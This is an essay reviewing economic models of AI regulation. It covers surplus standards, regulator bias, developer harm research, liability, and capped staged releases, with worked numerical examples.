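Armstrong and Vickers (2008), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, work out the best rule for an authority that can check the proposed project but cannot see the alternatives. The authority should forbid some projects that would be good for society, in the hope that the firm will propose better ones. The more profitable a project is, the further above the break-even point the authority should set the bar. Under some technical conditions, it should also permit a smaller share of projects when the firm is likely to have more to choose from. *Merger Policy with Merger Choice* similarly finds that an authority should demand larger consumer gains from mergers between larger firms.

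This result is in tension with Proposition 6, under which higher profit widens the range where the regulator is not allowed to ban a product. Proposition 6 comes from the main model, which covers products that are hard to modify, so rejecting one never leads the developer to offer a safer version. Some deliberate over-caution may therefore be useful for AI models that the developer hosts and can still change, while Proposition 6 applies better to models that the public can download.

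Armstrong and Vickers also find a case for leniency. If a firm must work to find projects, the authority may do best to permit some that are bad for society, because the prospect of approval encourages the firm to search.

Another reason to have an agency put consumers first is that companies lobby and consumers mostly don't. *Consumer Surplus vs. Welfare Standard in a Political Economy Model* (Neven and Röller, 2000) models how lobbying affects merger decisions. In the model, an agency told to maximise total welfare clears some harmful mergers because of lobbying. An agency told to look after consumers blocks some beneficial mergers, but lobbying makes it block fewer. The consumer standard does better when mergers are large and the agency's dealings are not very transparent.

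Products B and C show how this could work for risky products. Figueroa and colleagues suggest modeling industry influence as a transfer x from the firm to the regulator, whose payoff becomes V + x − h + L(h). With expected harm at $1 million, the consumer-minded regulator would allow B for a transfer of $0.5 million, less than the $1.5 million B's developer has at stake. Allowing C would take $0.7 million, more than C's developer could earn. The regulator would therefore make the planner's choice in both cases. A regulator that already counted profit would need only $0.2 million to allow C, which it ought to ban.

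This idealised case assumes that influence works perfectly and wastes nothing. A lobbied regulator may still be much too strict or much too lenient. But if AI companies have real influence over an agency, forbidding it to ban products could remove a useful counterweight.

Farrell and Katz make a similar point about negotiation. If an agency bargains with companies, the outcome will partly reflect what the companies want, so the agency should start from a position that gives profit less than full weight. The US government and AI companies bargained over access to GPT-5.6 in this way.

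These arguments show that a consumer standard can raise total surplus, but not how often it does. Farrell and Katz conclude that economists are far from being able to say that the consumer standard is the better one.

### Regulators that favour industry

Some governments want their AI companies to beat foreign rivals. The U.S. Department of Commerce gave CAISI, the NIST centre that tested GPT-5.6, the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "regulation sacrifice" for giving up AI safeguards for national advantage. Its examples include a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that Congress considered. Supporters of the moratorium warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China.

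Figueroa and colleagues do not analyse a regulator with this bias, so what follows is an extension of their model. Suppose that the regulator counts the developer's profit in full but only half of the harm, because the other half falls on people abroad. It then makes the opposite mistakes:

- It allows C, since it compares a value of $0.8 million with a harm of only $0.5 million.
- It investigates A and B too little, with a 30% chance of discovering the harm instead of 80%.
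- It investigates C too little as well, at 42% instead of 72%.

The limits in Proposition 6 would not help, because the budget cap and the limits on bans are ceilings that this regulator has no wish to reach. Fines would not help either, because they move money between developers and consumers, and this regulator cares about both equally. A legislature would need minimum requirements instead, such as a set amount of testing for each model, a duty to withhold models whose expected harm exceeds their value, or a right for outsiders to demand a review. Limits written for an over-cautious agency would make an industry-friendly one worse if they also constrained its less friendly successor.

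Work on mergers suggests that a national authority's bias depends on whether its country mainly makes or mainly buys a product. *International Aspects of Merger Policy* (Breinlich, Nocke and Schutz, 2016) surveys models in which national authorities ignore effects on foreigners. When the profits go abroad, an authority tends to be too strict because it ignores them. When the country is a net exporter, its authority tends to favour producers and may approve mergers that hurt customers abroad.

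A country that imports its frontier models would therefore tend to act like the consumer-minded regulator, even if its law required the agency to count all domestic gains. The premise of Figueroa and colleagues may fit such countries better than it fits the United States. Breinlich, Nocke and Schutz (2020), in *Merger Policy in a Quantitative Model of International Trade*, matched a model to industry data from the United States and Canada and found that a merger policy designed for domestic consumers would be too tough from the other country's viewpoint in the vast majority of sectors. In these models, though, mergers harm customers through higher prices, whereas a hacking tool can also harm people in countries that never bought it.

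Giving every affected country a veto over a product would solve only part of the problem. According to the 2016 survey, vetoes prevent approvals that make the world as a whole worse off, but they also let one country block something that benefits the rest far more than it hurts that country.

In the Fable episode, the US government acted against a leading American company, which doesn't fit with simple favouritism. National security officials may care about a kind of harm that neither a consumer agency nor an industry ministry would prioritise, and the same government can contain all three.

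### What competition does to the gap

Figueroa and colleagues take V and π as fixed, but competition can force a developer to cut its price, which narrows the gap. If a price cut moves $0.5 million from B's developer to its users, V and π both become $1 million, and the consumer-minded regulator no longer has a reason to ban B.

A developer might make that cut voluntarily to avoid a ban. Farrell and Katz propose a similar approach for mergers, where firms commit to a price that leaves consumers no worse off. If the firms still want to merge, the merger must benefit society as a whole. Unlike a fine, such a commitment needs no proof of harm, so it could work where fines fail. It might even replace the rule against banning products like B. Farrell and Katz also warn that an agency free to strike such deals could demand unrelated concessions without court review.

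The developer's lost profit can also overstate the error a regulator makes by ignoring profit. In the earlier example of a million users who could switch to a rival model, a ban destroyed $5 million of value a month. The banned developer lost $20 million of profit, but the rival gained the same amount, so the whole $5 million loss fell on users. A regulator that counted only consumer surplus would have calculated the loss correctly. Ignoring profit matters most when users have no close substitute, as when one developer is well ahead of all the others.

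Some forms of competition don't change the gap between consumer and total surplus. When Figueroa and colleagues add a second firm to their model, the two firms compete for the whole market, and the winner earns the same profit as a monopolist would.

AI models also reach many people through other companies, which makes it less clear who counts as a consumer. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, give the example of Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which train OpenAI's models further on their own legal data and sell the results as legal assistants. If V covers the gains of a model's direct customers, it includes these companies' profits. If V covers only the gains of final users, those profits fall into the surplus gap, making it larger than OpenAI's own profit.

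In their economic model, stronger price competition among such companies helps consumers only when computing power or data preparation is expensive. Otherwise, lower prices discourage the companies from improving their products, and consumers lose at least as much from the lower quality as they save. Stronger competition over quality always helps consumers, and it also raises the profit of the developer that supplies the underlying model.

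## Who should look for the harm: developers before release or regulators after it

In the examples so far, the regulator did all the investigating. Developers can also study a product's harm before release, and they usually know the product better than the regulator does. Figueroa and colleagues call this pre-release harm research "responsible innovation". They find that when some of this research is worthwhile, a legislature can get efficient decisions from the regulator or efficient research from the developer, but not both.

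### What harm research costs

Harm research takes people and computing power that could have gone into the product. Figueroa and colleagues cite OpenAI, which promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on long-term risks but did not deliver it, and then disbanded the team.

In the model, a developer that spends a share p of its resources on harm research discovers the harm with probability p, and its product works with probability F(1 − p). The slope of F when the product gets all the resources, written f(1), measures how much the first bit of harm research lowers the product's chance of working. If f(1) = 1, moving the first 1% of resources to harm research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. If f(1) is close to zero, the same move barely lowers it, because the last few people working on the product were adding almost nothing.

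A planner compares this cost with two amounts. U is the average gain from releasing a product whose harm nobody knows yet, with an efficient regulator ready to investigate. K is the extra gain from knowing the harm at release. The planner chooses p to maximise F(1 − p) × (U + Kp). By Lemma 2 and Proposition 1 in the article, some harm research is efficient if and only if

K > f(1) × U.

The best amount, p*, then satisfies Z(p*) × K = U + K, where Z(p) = F(1 − p)/f(1 − p) + 1 − p. Figueroa and colleagues write in their 2026 article that f(1) must be "not too low" for harm research to be efficient, but the inequality requires f(1) to be low enough that moving resources does little damage to the product.

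Product B has a social value of $2 million and a 10% chance of doing $10 million of harm. With an efficient regulator, U is $1.32 million. Someone who knew B's harm at release would keep it only if it were harmless, for an average gain of 0.9 × $2 million = $1.8 million. K is the difference, $0.48 million. Harm research is worthwhile if f(1) is below 0.48/1.32, or about 0.36. If the chance of success falls one-for-one with the resources moved to harm research, f(1) is 1 and the developer should do no harm research. If the chance falls slowly at first, as with F(1 − p) = 1 − p², the developer should spend a sixth of its resources on harm research, which lowers the chance of success from 100% to 97%. The examples below use this second case.

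The efficient share rises from 17% to 27% if the regulator's investigations cost five times as much. It is also higher for less valuable products, because society loses less when they fail. The share is 42% for product C, which has the same risk as B but a social value of only $0.8 million.

Figueroa and colleagues suggest that firms and regulators share the work of looking for harm when it is costly for both. Their example is gene editing, where firms depend on scarce molecular biologists and regulators lack expertise. Frontier AI is probably similar, since skilled AI researchers are scarce in companies and scarcer in government.

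### Why developers stop looking

A developer's average profit is π̂ if everyone knows the harm at release and Â if nobody does. Under Proposition 5, the developer researches the harm only if π̂ − Â > f(1) × Â, which is the planner's condition with profit in place of social value.

Suppose the legislature has adopted the limits that make a consumer-minded regulator choose as the planner would. Under those limits, the regulator cannot ban product B without proof and can have at most an 80% chance of discovering the harm. B earns its developer $1.5 million if it stays on sale. For simplicity, there are no fines.

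- If the developer's research reveals the harm, B stays on sale only if it is harmless. The developer's average profit is π̂ = 0.9 × $1.5 million = $1.35 million.
- If the research reveals nothing, the regulator investigates. It discovers the harm with probability 0.8, and the developer again averages $1.35 million. Otherwise the regulator must leave B on sale, and the developer earns the full $1.5 million. So Â = 0.8 × $1.35 million + 0.2 × $1.5 million = $1.38 million.

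Discovering the harm early therefore costs the developer $30,000 on average, before counting the lower chance of success. Fines for proven harm would add to that cost.

In the model, the developer does no research on product C, even though the regulator bans C if nobody learns anything and early proof that it is harmless would save it. The limits for C set the fine at the developer's entire profit, even when C turns out to be harmless, so the developer earns nothing whether or not C is banned. Figueroa and colleagues break this tie by assuming that research has a tiny extra cost. In an appendix to the 2025 paper, they add a set-up cost, and the developer then would not make C at all.

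Proposition 7 proves that, for any product, the developer does no research into harm if the regulator's decisions are efficient. This is not a problem when the efficient amount of research is zero. Otherwise, the legislature can't have both efficient decisions and the efficient amount of research.

### Making the regulator worse on purpose

A developer will look for harm if the regulator is likely to ban its product when evidence is lacking. Proposition 8 shows how a legislature can create this incentive when expected harm exceeds consumer surplus, V. The legislature lets the regulator ban products without proof of harm, cuts the regulator's budget below the efficient level, and keeps fines below the developer's full profit. The regulator then often learns nothing and bans the product, so the developer does its own research to avoid the ban.

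For the developer to do the efficient amount of research on C, the regulator's chance of discovering harm must be capped at 36% instead of 72%. The developer must also pay at least $0.1 million of its $0.5 million profit if C turns out to be harmless, because without that payment the regulator would investigate even less than the cap allows.

No regime can induce research when expected harm is below V. In their introduction, Figueroa and colleagues suggest that allowing bans without proof could restore the incentive when expected harm is small. Under Proposition 8, this works only if expected harm is still above V. Below V, the developer knows that the regulator does not want to ban the product, so the power to ban gives the developer no reason to do the research.

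The price of inducing research differs greatly between products:

| Average gain to society ($ million) | Product B | Product C |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient regulator, no developer research | 1.32 | 0.26 |
| Distorted regulator, efficient developer research | 1.14 | 0.34 |
| Planner controls both | 1.36 | 0.37 |

B is worth keeping when nobody knows its harm, so banning it in that case destroys a lot of value in exchange for a little research. The planner would ban C in that case anyway, so the threat of a ban destroys no value, and the only loss comes from the regulator investigating less.

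Figueroa and colleagues also searched numerically for the regime that does best once both distortions count. Three of their eight cases, all with S = 2 and V = 1, show the pattern:

| Expected harm | Developer research: efficient | Developer research: best regime | Regulator's chance of discovery: efficient | Regulator's chance of discovery: best regime | Bans without proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
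| 1.49 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | Forbidden |
| 1.65 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.68 | Allowed |
| 2.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.45 | Allowed |

At 1.49, the best regime does without developer research, even though the planner would have the developer spend 40% of its resources on it. At 1.65, the best regime induces nearly the efficient amount through the threat of a ban, and the regulator's budget is larger than the planner would choose. At 2.46, the fines are lower and the regulator's budget is smaller.

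The earlier rule for moderate harm forbids bans without proof, but in the middle row the best regime allows them once the developer's research is also considered. The switch is abrupt, so two experts whose estimates of expected harm differ by about a tenth could recommend opposite rules on bans.

The developer's profit also matters. In the 2025 paper, Figueroa and colleagues hold expected harm at 1.65 and consumer surplus at 1 while profit rises. The best regime allows bans without proof until social value reaches 2.2, when profit is 1.2, and forbids them above that. This is only one numerical example, but it supports the claim that a regulator's powers should depend on the gap between total and consumer surplus.

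### Leniency for developers who disclose harm

Based on these results, Figueroa and colleagues recommended in the introduction to the 2025 paper that technologies regulators find hard to assess be banned if the harm remains unknown after a perhaps limited investigation. If the firm itself proves harm, they said, the regulator should be "lenient". The 2026 article does not repeat the advice on leniency, but it still recommends limits on fines when firms should do the research.

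The leniency is modest, since in the case with expected harm of 2.46 the fines come to about 68% of the profit from a product that stays on sale. Nor does the leniency protect a developer that discovers its product is disastrous, because the regulator still bans any product whose harm exceeds V plus the fine. The developer looks for harm because it may find good news, or bad news mild enough to leave it some profit.

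In the model, the fine depends only on the size of the harm, not on who discovered it. Real leniency could distinguish between discovery by the developer and discovery by the regulator, an option Figueroa and colleagues do not analyse. Suppose that B's developer pays nothing if its own research shows that B is harmless, but pays $0.54 million if the regulator has to establish this. As before, the regulator cannot ban B without proof and has at most an 80% chance of discovery. The developer's average profit is then $1.35 million if its research succeeds and $0.99 million if it doesn't. By the formula in Lemma 2, it spends exactly a sixth of its resources on harm research, and society gets the full $1.36 million.

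So at least for B, the conflict between good regulation and developer research comes from charging the same amount whoever does the research. The $0.54 million resembles a testing fee more than a penalty. For C, the same approach gets society $0.35 million of the possible $0.37 million. It falls short because the developer now does too much research.

### When developers race

Figueroa and colleagues add a second developer in Proposition 9. Each developer needs a breakthrough, and if both succeed, they compete for the whole market. The winner depends on luck, whose importance is measured by σ, and on how much each developer spent on its product. If either developer's research succeeds, everyone learns the harm.

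Each competing developer does less harm research than a monopolist would, because moving resources away from its product makes it more likely to lose to a rival. A developer has less to lose by doing this when luck decides most of the outcome, which a higher σ represents. In the paper's numerical example, a monopolist devotes 47.5% of its resources to harm research. When σ is 0.5, each competitor devotes nothing. When σ is 1, each devotes 18%, and the chance that at least one discovers the harm is 33%. When σ is 1.75, each devotes 29%, and that chance is 49.9%, slightly higher than under monopoly.

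The favourable result depends on one developer's research revealing the harm of the other's product. Two AI models trained in similar ways may share some flaws, but a test of one company's safeguards reveals little about another's. If each developer learned only about its own product, every product would get less scrutiny than a monopolist's product would, no matter how large a role luck played.

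### Making developers pay for harm nobody found

An older result points the other way. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) studies firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their activities are. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises it as finding that strict liability leads such firms to acquire the socially optimal amount of information. Under negligence rules, where a firm pays only if it was careless, the result depends on the details of the rule.

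Strict liability gives a developer about the right incentive to look for harm, because ignorance no longer protects it from having to pay. Suppose there is no regulator and B's developer must pay for all the harm B does, whether or not anyone discovered it beforehand. If the developer sells B without knowing the harm, it earns $1.5 million and pays $1 million on average, leaving $0.5 million. If it knows the harm, it sells B only when B is harmless and earns an average of $1.35 million. Knowing is therefore worth $0.85 million to the developer, close to the $0.80 million it is worth to society.

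But the developer must be able to pay. If it can lose at most the $1.5 million it earned from B, it makes $1.35 million on average whether or not it knows the harm, so it has no incentive to find out. Figueroa and colleagues impose this limit on fines throughout, which is partly why they find fines so ineffective. Liability gives a rich AI company a real incentive to investigate ordinary harms, but a weaker one to investigate harms larger than its assets.

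Insurance can also weaken the incentive to look for harm. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that when fairly priced insurance is available, a risk-averse firm may prefer not to learn how dangerous it is, because a firm that doesn't know can insure against the chance of being one of the dangerous ones.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. Liability is inadequate because victims may not sue and firms may be unable to pay, and regulation is inadequate because regulators lack knowledge about risk.

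### Requiring evidence before release

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares liability, orders to withdraw a product, and approval before release. In its model, evidence about a product builds up gradually, first through costly tests and then through experience on the market. A planner would abandon the tests if the probability that the product is good fell to the lowest of three thresholds, withdraw a released product at the middle one, and release a product at the highest. Without regulation, the firm would release the product at once and never withdraw it.

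A regulator that controls approval can make the firm test, because the firm cannot earn anything until the evidence is good enough. The firm may even test too much, since it profits from approval but doesn't bear the harm if the product turns out to be bad. The best combination of tools depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm:

- If this benefit is small, the regulator should use the planner's thresholds for approval and withdrawal, and liability should discourage excessive testing.
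- If it is large, the firm has too little reason to test. The law should then remove liability and make both thresholds more lenient.

Henry and colleagues give COVID-19 vaccines as an example of a large benefit. Governments pressed for faster approval and promised vaccine makers protection from lawsuits.

The benefit to others roughly corresponds to consumer surplus, V. Both teams therefore recommend a lighter financial burden on firms when consumers receive most of a product's value. In their 2025 paper's numerical work, Figueroa and colleagues found that low fines are best in that case. But they would let the regulator ban such products without proof, while Henry and colleagues would have it withdraw them less readily. In Figueroa and colleagues' model, the threat of a ban is the only reason to research harm, whereas in Henry and colleagues' model the need for approval already provides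 one.

### How well the assumptions fit AI models

The products in the main model are hard to modify, but the developer of a hosted AI model can patch it or add safeguards. Suppose B's developer could remove a dangerous flaw for $0.2 million at any time. It would still prefer not to know about the flaw, because it saves the $0.2 million if nobody finds it. Proposition 7 therefore still holds when repairs are cheap, but it fails if they cost much less before release than after it. If the flaw costs $0.1 million to fix before release and $1 million afterwards, and the regulator has a 90% chance of finding it, the developer earns an average of $1.49 million when it knows early and $1.41 million when it doesn't, which gives it a small incentive to look.

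Developers can also conceal what they find, whereas in the model everyone learns the result. Figueroa and colleagues expect regulators to respond with more caution, and they leave open whether developers would then do more research or less. If the regulator bans a product when nobody reports any evidence, a developer gains nothing by hiding proof of serious harm, because the product will be banned whether or not the regulator finds the harm. The developer benefits from hiding the proof only if the product would otherwise stay on sale. Requiring evidence before release is therefore fairly robust to concealment, but not to falsified results, which outside evaluators might catch.

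Liability creates its own reasons for secrecy. Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, studies sellers who must compensate the first victims of a harm that nobody could have known about. The seller may secretly test too much, so that it can drop or fix a harmful product before the public notices. It may also test too little, because it fears a whistle-blower will leak a bad result. Many employees at an AI company could see a test result, so too little testing may be the greater danger there.

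Evidence about an AI model usually comes from test scores and incident reports that shift the probability of harm, and seldom from a single discovery. Figueroa and colleagues argue that their reasoning still applies if regulators act once the evidence meets a legal standard of proof. Henry and colleagues' work supports a weaker version of Proposition 7. When the regulator can only order withdrawals, the firm they study does some testing if the evidence is close to the point that would trigger a withdrawal. If the evidence already looks good enough, the firm releases the product without further tests. A developer whose model looks safe would thus behave much as Proposition 7 predicts. A limited first release would reduce the risk of gathering some of the later evidence.

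The model assumes that regulators cannot test a product before release. CAISI did test GPT-5.6 before its release, but the assumption matters less than it seems. In the model, sales and harm both stop during an investigation, so an investigation just before launch has the same effect as one just after. The power to delay the launch matters more. If a developer may release its product whatever the testers find, early government testing gives it no more reason to do its own research than a later investigation would.

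New abilities may also appear suddenly as developers make models larger. The formulas for the best amount of research assume that F(x)/f(x) + x always rises with x. This assumption can fail if the chance of success jumps near full funding. Figueroa and colleagues acknowledge that technologies with "emergent capabilities" may violate it and that several equilibria could then exist. A legislature could then no longer rely on the budget in Proposition 8 to produce the efficient amount of research. Proposition 7 does not need the assumption. If the product stays on sale when nobody knows its harm, more research lowers both the chance of success and the profit that follows, whatever the shape of F.

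Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow also affect when anyone can look for harm. If a dangerous ability appears only in the full-sized model, tests on smaller versions will miss it, and the developer has to look for harm after training. Research at that stage no longer takes resources away from building the model, but it delays the launch. A developer with a close rival may lose more from that delay than it would have lost by diverting resources earlier.

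## Harm that nobody can estimate: disagreement, irreversible loss and staged release

In every example so far, the regulator and the developer agreed on how likely each level of harm was. Neither knew whether product B would do $10 million of harm, but both put the chance at 10%. Such agreement is often unrealistic for frontier AI. Experts disagree widely about the worst outcomes, and for some outcomes nobody has a sound basis for any estimate.

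### Known, disputed and missing probabilities

If a regulator knows from long experience how often a product does harm and how much, it can apply the planner's rule as intended, by calculating expected harm and comparing it with social value to reach a decision.

The rule is hard to apply when people disagree about the probability of harm. Suppose a model with a social value of $40 million a month might do $10 billion of harm in a month. One evaluator puts the chance at 0.01% and another at 1%. Expected harm is then $1 million for the first and $100 million for the second, so they reach opposite conclusions, and the rule gives a regulator no way to choose between them. Averaging the two gives about $50 million, which still exceeds the model's social value and so leads to the pessimist's conclusion. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites forecasts of extreme AI risks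 with gaps this wide, in which the 25th and 75th percentiles differ by a factor of about 100.

Sometimes people can imagine the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* calls this "Knightian uncertainty", after the economist Frank Knight. E[h] then cannot be calculated or compared with S. A regulator could instead follow the maximin rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst case, but would then ban any model whose worst imaginable harm exceeded its value, however far-fetched that harm was. *Knightian Uncertainty* warns that eliminating the worst case can impose high costs, remove large benefits or "miracles", and create uncertain risks of its own. For example, banning a frontier model might push its users towards a rival that nobody has tested.

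A regulator may not need an exact probability, though. In the example above, the model is worth allowing if the chance of the $10 billion harm is below 0.4% ($40 million ÷ $10 billion). People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree on whether it is above or below 0.4%, although the two evaluators described earlier do not.

### When the worst cases dominate the sum

Writing about climate change in 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that expected loss may be infinite. People have few observations of rare disasters, so they are unsure how widely the possible outcomes spread. Allowing for this uncertainty makes the tail of the distribution "fat", meaning that the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as its size grows. Weitzman also made the common assumption that losses hurt more as people get poorer, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Together,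 these imply that the expected loss is infinite and that society should be willing to give up almost everything for a small reduction in the risk.

A simplified example in dollars shows how much expected harm can depend on the worst case assumed. Suppose the chance of harm above $100 million is 10%, the chance of harm above $10 billion is 1%, and the chance of harm above $1 trillion is 0.1%. The probability falls only tenfold each time the harm rises a hundredfold, following the rule that the chance of harm above x million dollars is 1/√x. Expected harm is then about $2 billion if the worst possible harm is $1 trillion, about $20 billion if it is $100 trillion, and infinite if harm has no upper limit.

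William Nordhaus developed the main reply, which is that the result depends on treating some losses as unlimited. People accept small risks of death for modest gains whenever they drive somewhere, so they don't treat even their own death as infinitely bad. If losses have a maximum, expected loss is finite and the planner's rule works again in principle. But Weitzman had already pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on the maximum. In the dollar example, a hundredfold change in the maximum changes expected harm tenfold. An agency that applied the rule to such a risk would be basing its decision mostly on its guess about the worst case. The benefits of AI may have a fat tail too, and if expected benefit and expected harm are both unlimited, the rule gives no answer.

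### Why optimistic developers release too early

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents a two-period economic model in which a developer and the rest of society can disagree about how harmful an AI system is. In the first period, the developer can release the system to everyone or to a limited group whose experience may reveal the harm. In the second, the system is either released to everyone or withdrawn. The developer is at least as optimistic about the harm as the rest of society. It sincerely believes its own estimate, which the regulator cannot observe.

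Society should release the system to everyone immediately if

u − σᵢ² ≥ (N + χ)σₑ².

Here u is the system's value to a user and σᵢ² is the harm the user can expect from it. Each user also causes expected harm of σₑ² to each of the N people in the population, and the developer suffers χ times that amount. This is the planner's rule applied to one user at a time. An unregulated developer counts only its own share of the harm to others, χσₑ², and uses its own lower estimate of σₑ².

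Suppose each user gains $20 from using the system, after allowing for harm to that user, and the regulator expects each user to cause $30 of harm to others. The expected net loss to society is then $10 per user. A developer that suffers none of the harm releases the system anyway.

Liability would solve this problem if everyone agreed about the odds of harm. A developer that expected to pay $30 in damages per user would hold back, but one that expects to pay only $5 goes ahead because it thinks it will earn $15 per user. The benefits of strict liability described earlier therefore depend on the developer and the regulator sharing the same estimate.

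The regulator could instead charge $30 per user in advance, based on its own estimate. That would stop the immediate release to everyone, but an optimistic developer would still run too large a test because it expects good results. To correct this, the regulator would have to tax optimists more than pessimists, and developers would then pretend to be pessimistic. A single tax rate can be right only on average.

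A cap on the number of users avoids the problem. Every developer in the model wants at least as many users as the regulator does, so each releases its system to exactly the permitted number, whatever it privately believes. The regulator then uses the test results to approve or withdraw the system. If the test reveals nothing, a system that was too risky for immediate release stays off the market.

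The case for the cap depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that developers are never more pessimistic than the regulator, which matters because a cap cannot make a cautious developer test its system on more people than it wants to. The second is that Guerreiro and colleagues measure society's gains and losses by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's estimate of $5 is correct, delaying the release costs society $15 per user. The cap lets a regulator act on its own judgment without knowing what developers think, but that judgment may be worse than theirs.

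The surplus gap has no role in this model. The developer is a monopolist that charges users everything the system is worth to them, so profit equals social value and consumer surplus is zero. The regulator gives equal weight to profit and consumer surplus. In an extension, users overlook the harm that a system does to them, for example by weakening their memory, and pay more for the system than it is worth to them. The developer then releases even more systems that it shouldn't, but the same remedy works.

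### How many people should test a model

A larger test is more likely to reveal the harm but exposes more people to it. In the model, a test on μ₁ people reveals useful information with probability (μ₁/κ)^α, where κ is the smallest group that is certain to reveal it. The lower α is, the more a small test can teach. When immediate release is too risky, the best size for the test group is

μ₁ = κ × min{(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), 1}.

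Λ is the value of the test's information divided by the expected loss per test user. That value is the average gain per person from being able to release the system later only if the results are good, and it gets more weight when the long run matters more.

Suppose the population N is one million, with α = 0.5, κ = 100,000 and Λ = 0.1. Then αΛN/κ = 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5. The exponent 1/(1 − α) is 2, and 0.5² = 0.25, so the regulator should allow 0.25 × 100,000 = 25,000 test users. The chance of learning is √0.25, or 50%.

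If each test user causes an expected loss of $10, Λ = 0.1 means the information is worth $1 for each of the million people. The test costs $250,000 and has a 50% chance of gaining $1 million, so society gains $250,000 on average after paying for the test. A test on 100,000 people would be certain to reveal the harm, but it would cost $1 million, as much as the information is worth.

Changing one number at a time shows how much the best test varies between products:

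| Setting | Test users | Chance of learning |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5, κ = 100,000, Λ = 0.1 | 25,000 | 50% |
| Information worth half as much (Λ = 0.05) | 6,250 | 25% |
| Information worth twice as much (Λ = 0.2) | 100,000 | 100% |
| Harm harder to detect (κ = 400,000) | 6,250 | 12.5% |
| Small tests teach more (α = 0.25) | About 15,700 | 63% |

When harm is harder to detect, the regulator learns less from each test user, but each user still faces the same risk, so the test group shrinks. The regulator then usually learns nothing, and the system stays off the market.

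The formula leaves out the fixed costs of running a test. If it included them, the regulator would neither release nor test some systems. In an earlier version of the model, the regulator exempted systems from testing if they differed little from existing ones. Rebelo explained in Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* (2024) that testing every trivial change would be like running a new clinical trial because an aspirin pill had changed colour.

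The formula also assumes that harm rises in proportion to the number of users. That may be wrong for catastrophic misuse, where one person can cause all the damage. Suppose one user in 100,000 would use a model for a devastating attack. A release to a million people would almost certainly reach such a user, and even a random test group of 25,000 would include one about 22% of the time. For this kind of risk, choosing testers carefully matters more than limiting their number.

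### Waiting, using and learning in private

Whether a regulator should slow a technology down depends partly on how society learns about its dangers. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a technology that spreads through many sectors while society gradually learns whether it is dangerous. This learning comes with time and doesn't depend on how many people use the technology. They find that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and then speeding up. Faster technical progress makes slower adoption optimal if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity.

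In a separate model from the one on liability, Gans assumes that society learns about the harm only by adopting the technology. According to Guerreiro and colleagues' summary, this can justify faster adoption when adoption is reversible. Both kinds of learning probably matter for AI, because methods for testing a model can improve before its release, but some misuse will appear only when many people have access.

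Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a harder case, in which the developer learns privately and the regulator doesn't know what it might learn, how fast, or whether it can learn anything. Development is also irreversible, because a society that has learned to build bombs cannot forget how. They look for the policy that gives the regulator the best result under the least favourable way the developer could learn. It has two parts:

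- The developer pays a fixed fee to take part, but no further charge as development proceeds.
- Development must stop at a hard quota, whatever the developer believes by then.

The developer in this model always wants to continue development at least as far as the regulator would with the same information. If the developer stops before the quota because of bad news, the regulator would therefore want to stop too. A charge on each step of development would distort that decision, but a fixed fee would not.

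The quota guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism". Suppose the developer continues as long as it sees less than a 30% chance that the technology is harmful, while the regulator would stop at anything above 10%. Months without a disaster might lower the developer's estimate from 29% to 20%. The developer would then continue with more confidence, even though the risk was still too high for the regulator. Without a hard limit, the regulator's worst-case losses are unbounded. This pattern is likely when disasters are rare and sudden, because a long quiet period is weaker evidence of safety than people think.

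If the regulator is learning too, it should adjust the quota, but only as its own beliefs change, and not raise it because a developer has grown more confident.

Liability also works badly when a developer could not pay for all the harm it might do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls such a developer "judgment-proof". Chen and Hua study this problem for products such as self-driving cars in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*. A well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of autonomy and the right research into ordinary risks. The rule may make the developer pay more than the actual damage for ordinary accidents, to discourage it from giving the product too much autonomy. But liability cannot produce fully efficient results when developers can direct research specifically at extreme risks, and the 2026 version of the paper adds that regulations limiting such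 risks can do better. One product may therefore need liability for its ordinary harms and direct limits for its extreme ones.

Guerreiro and colleagues also consider a developer that can pay no more than its revenue. In their model, liability then fails even if everyone shares the same beliefs. Taxes set in advance still lead to the right final decision but make the test too large. Capping the number of test users, then approving or withdrawing the product, gets both the test size and the final decision right.

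### One procedure with different settings

These models support a weaker kind of tailoring than Figueroa and colleagues propose. Their regime lets a regulator ban some products without proof, but not others. Guerreiro and colleagues give the regulator the same powers over every AI system. It can allow immediate release or require a test, and after a test it approves or withdraws the system. Only the threshold for testing and the size of the test group vary. Koh and Sanguanmoo likewise recommend one structure for every technology, with a fee and a quota that depend on the case.

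A legislature could write such a procedure into law and let the regulator set the numbers. Small errors in those numbers would often matter little. If the true value of Λ is 0.1 but the regulator uses 0.09, it allows 20,250 test users instead of 25,000, and the average gain from the test falls by only 1%. If it uses 0.05, the gain falls by a quarter. In the regime Figueroa and colleagues propose, by contrast, a small error in estimating expected harm can reverse the rule on bans. A small error can still switch the choice between a test and immediate release, however.

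Rules may need to vary more by sector than this. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* concludes that uniform regulation across sectors helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the best policy might combine a general tax on machine learning with restrictions on its use in particular sectors. A single frontier model is used in many sectors, so sector-specific rules would apply to its uses rather than to the model.

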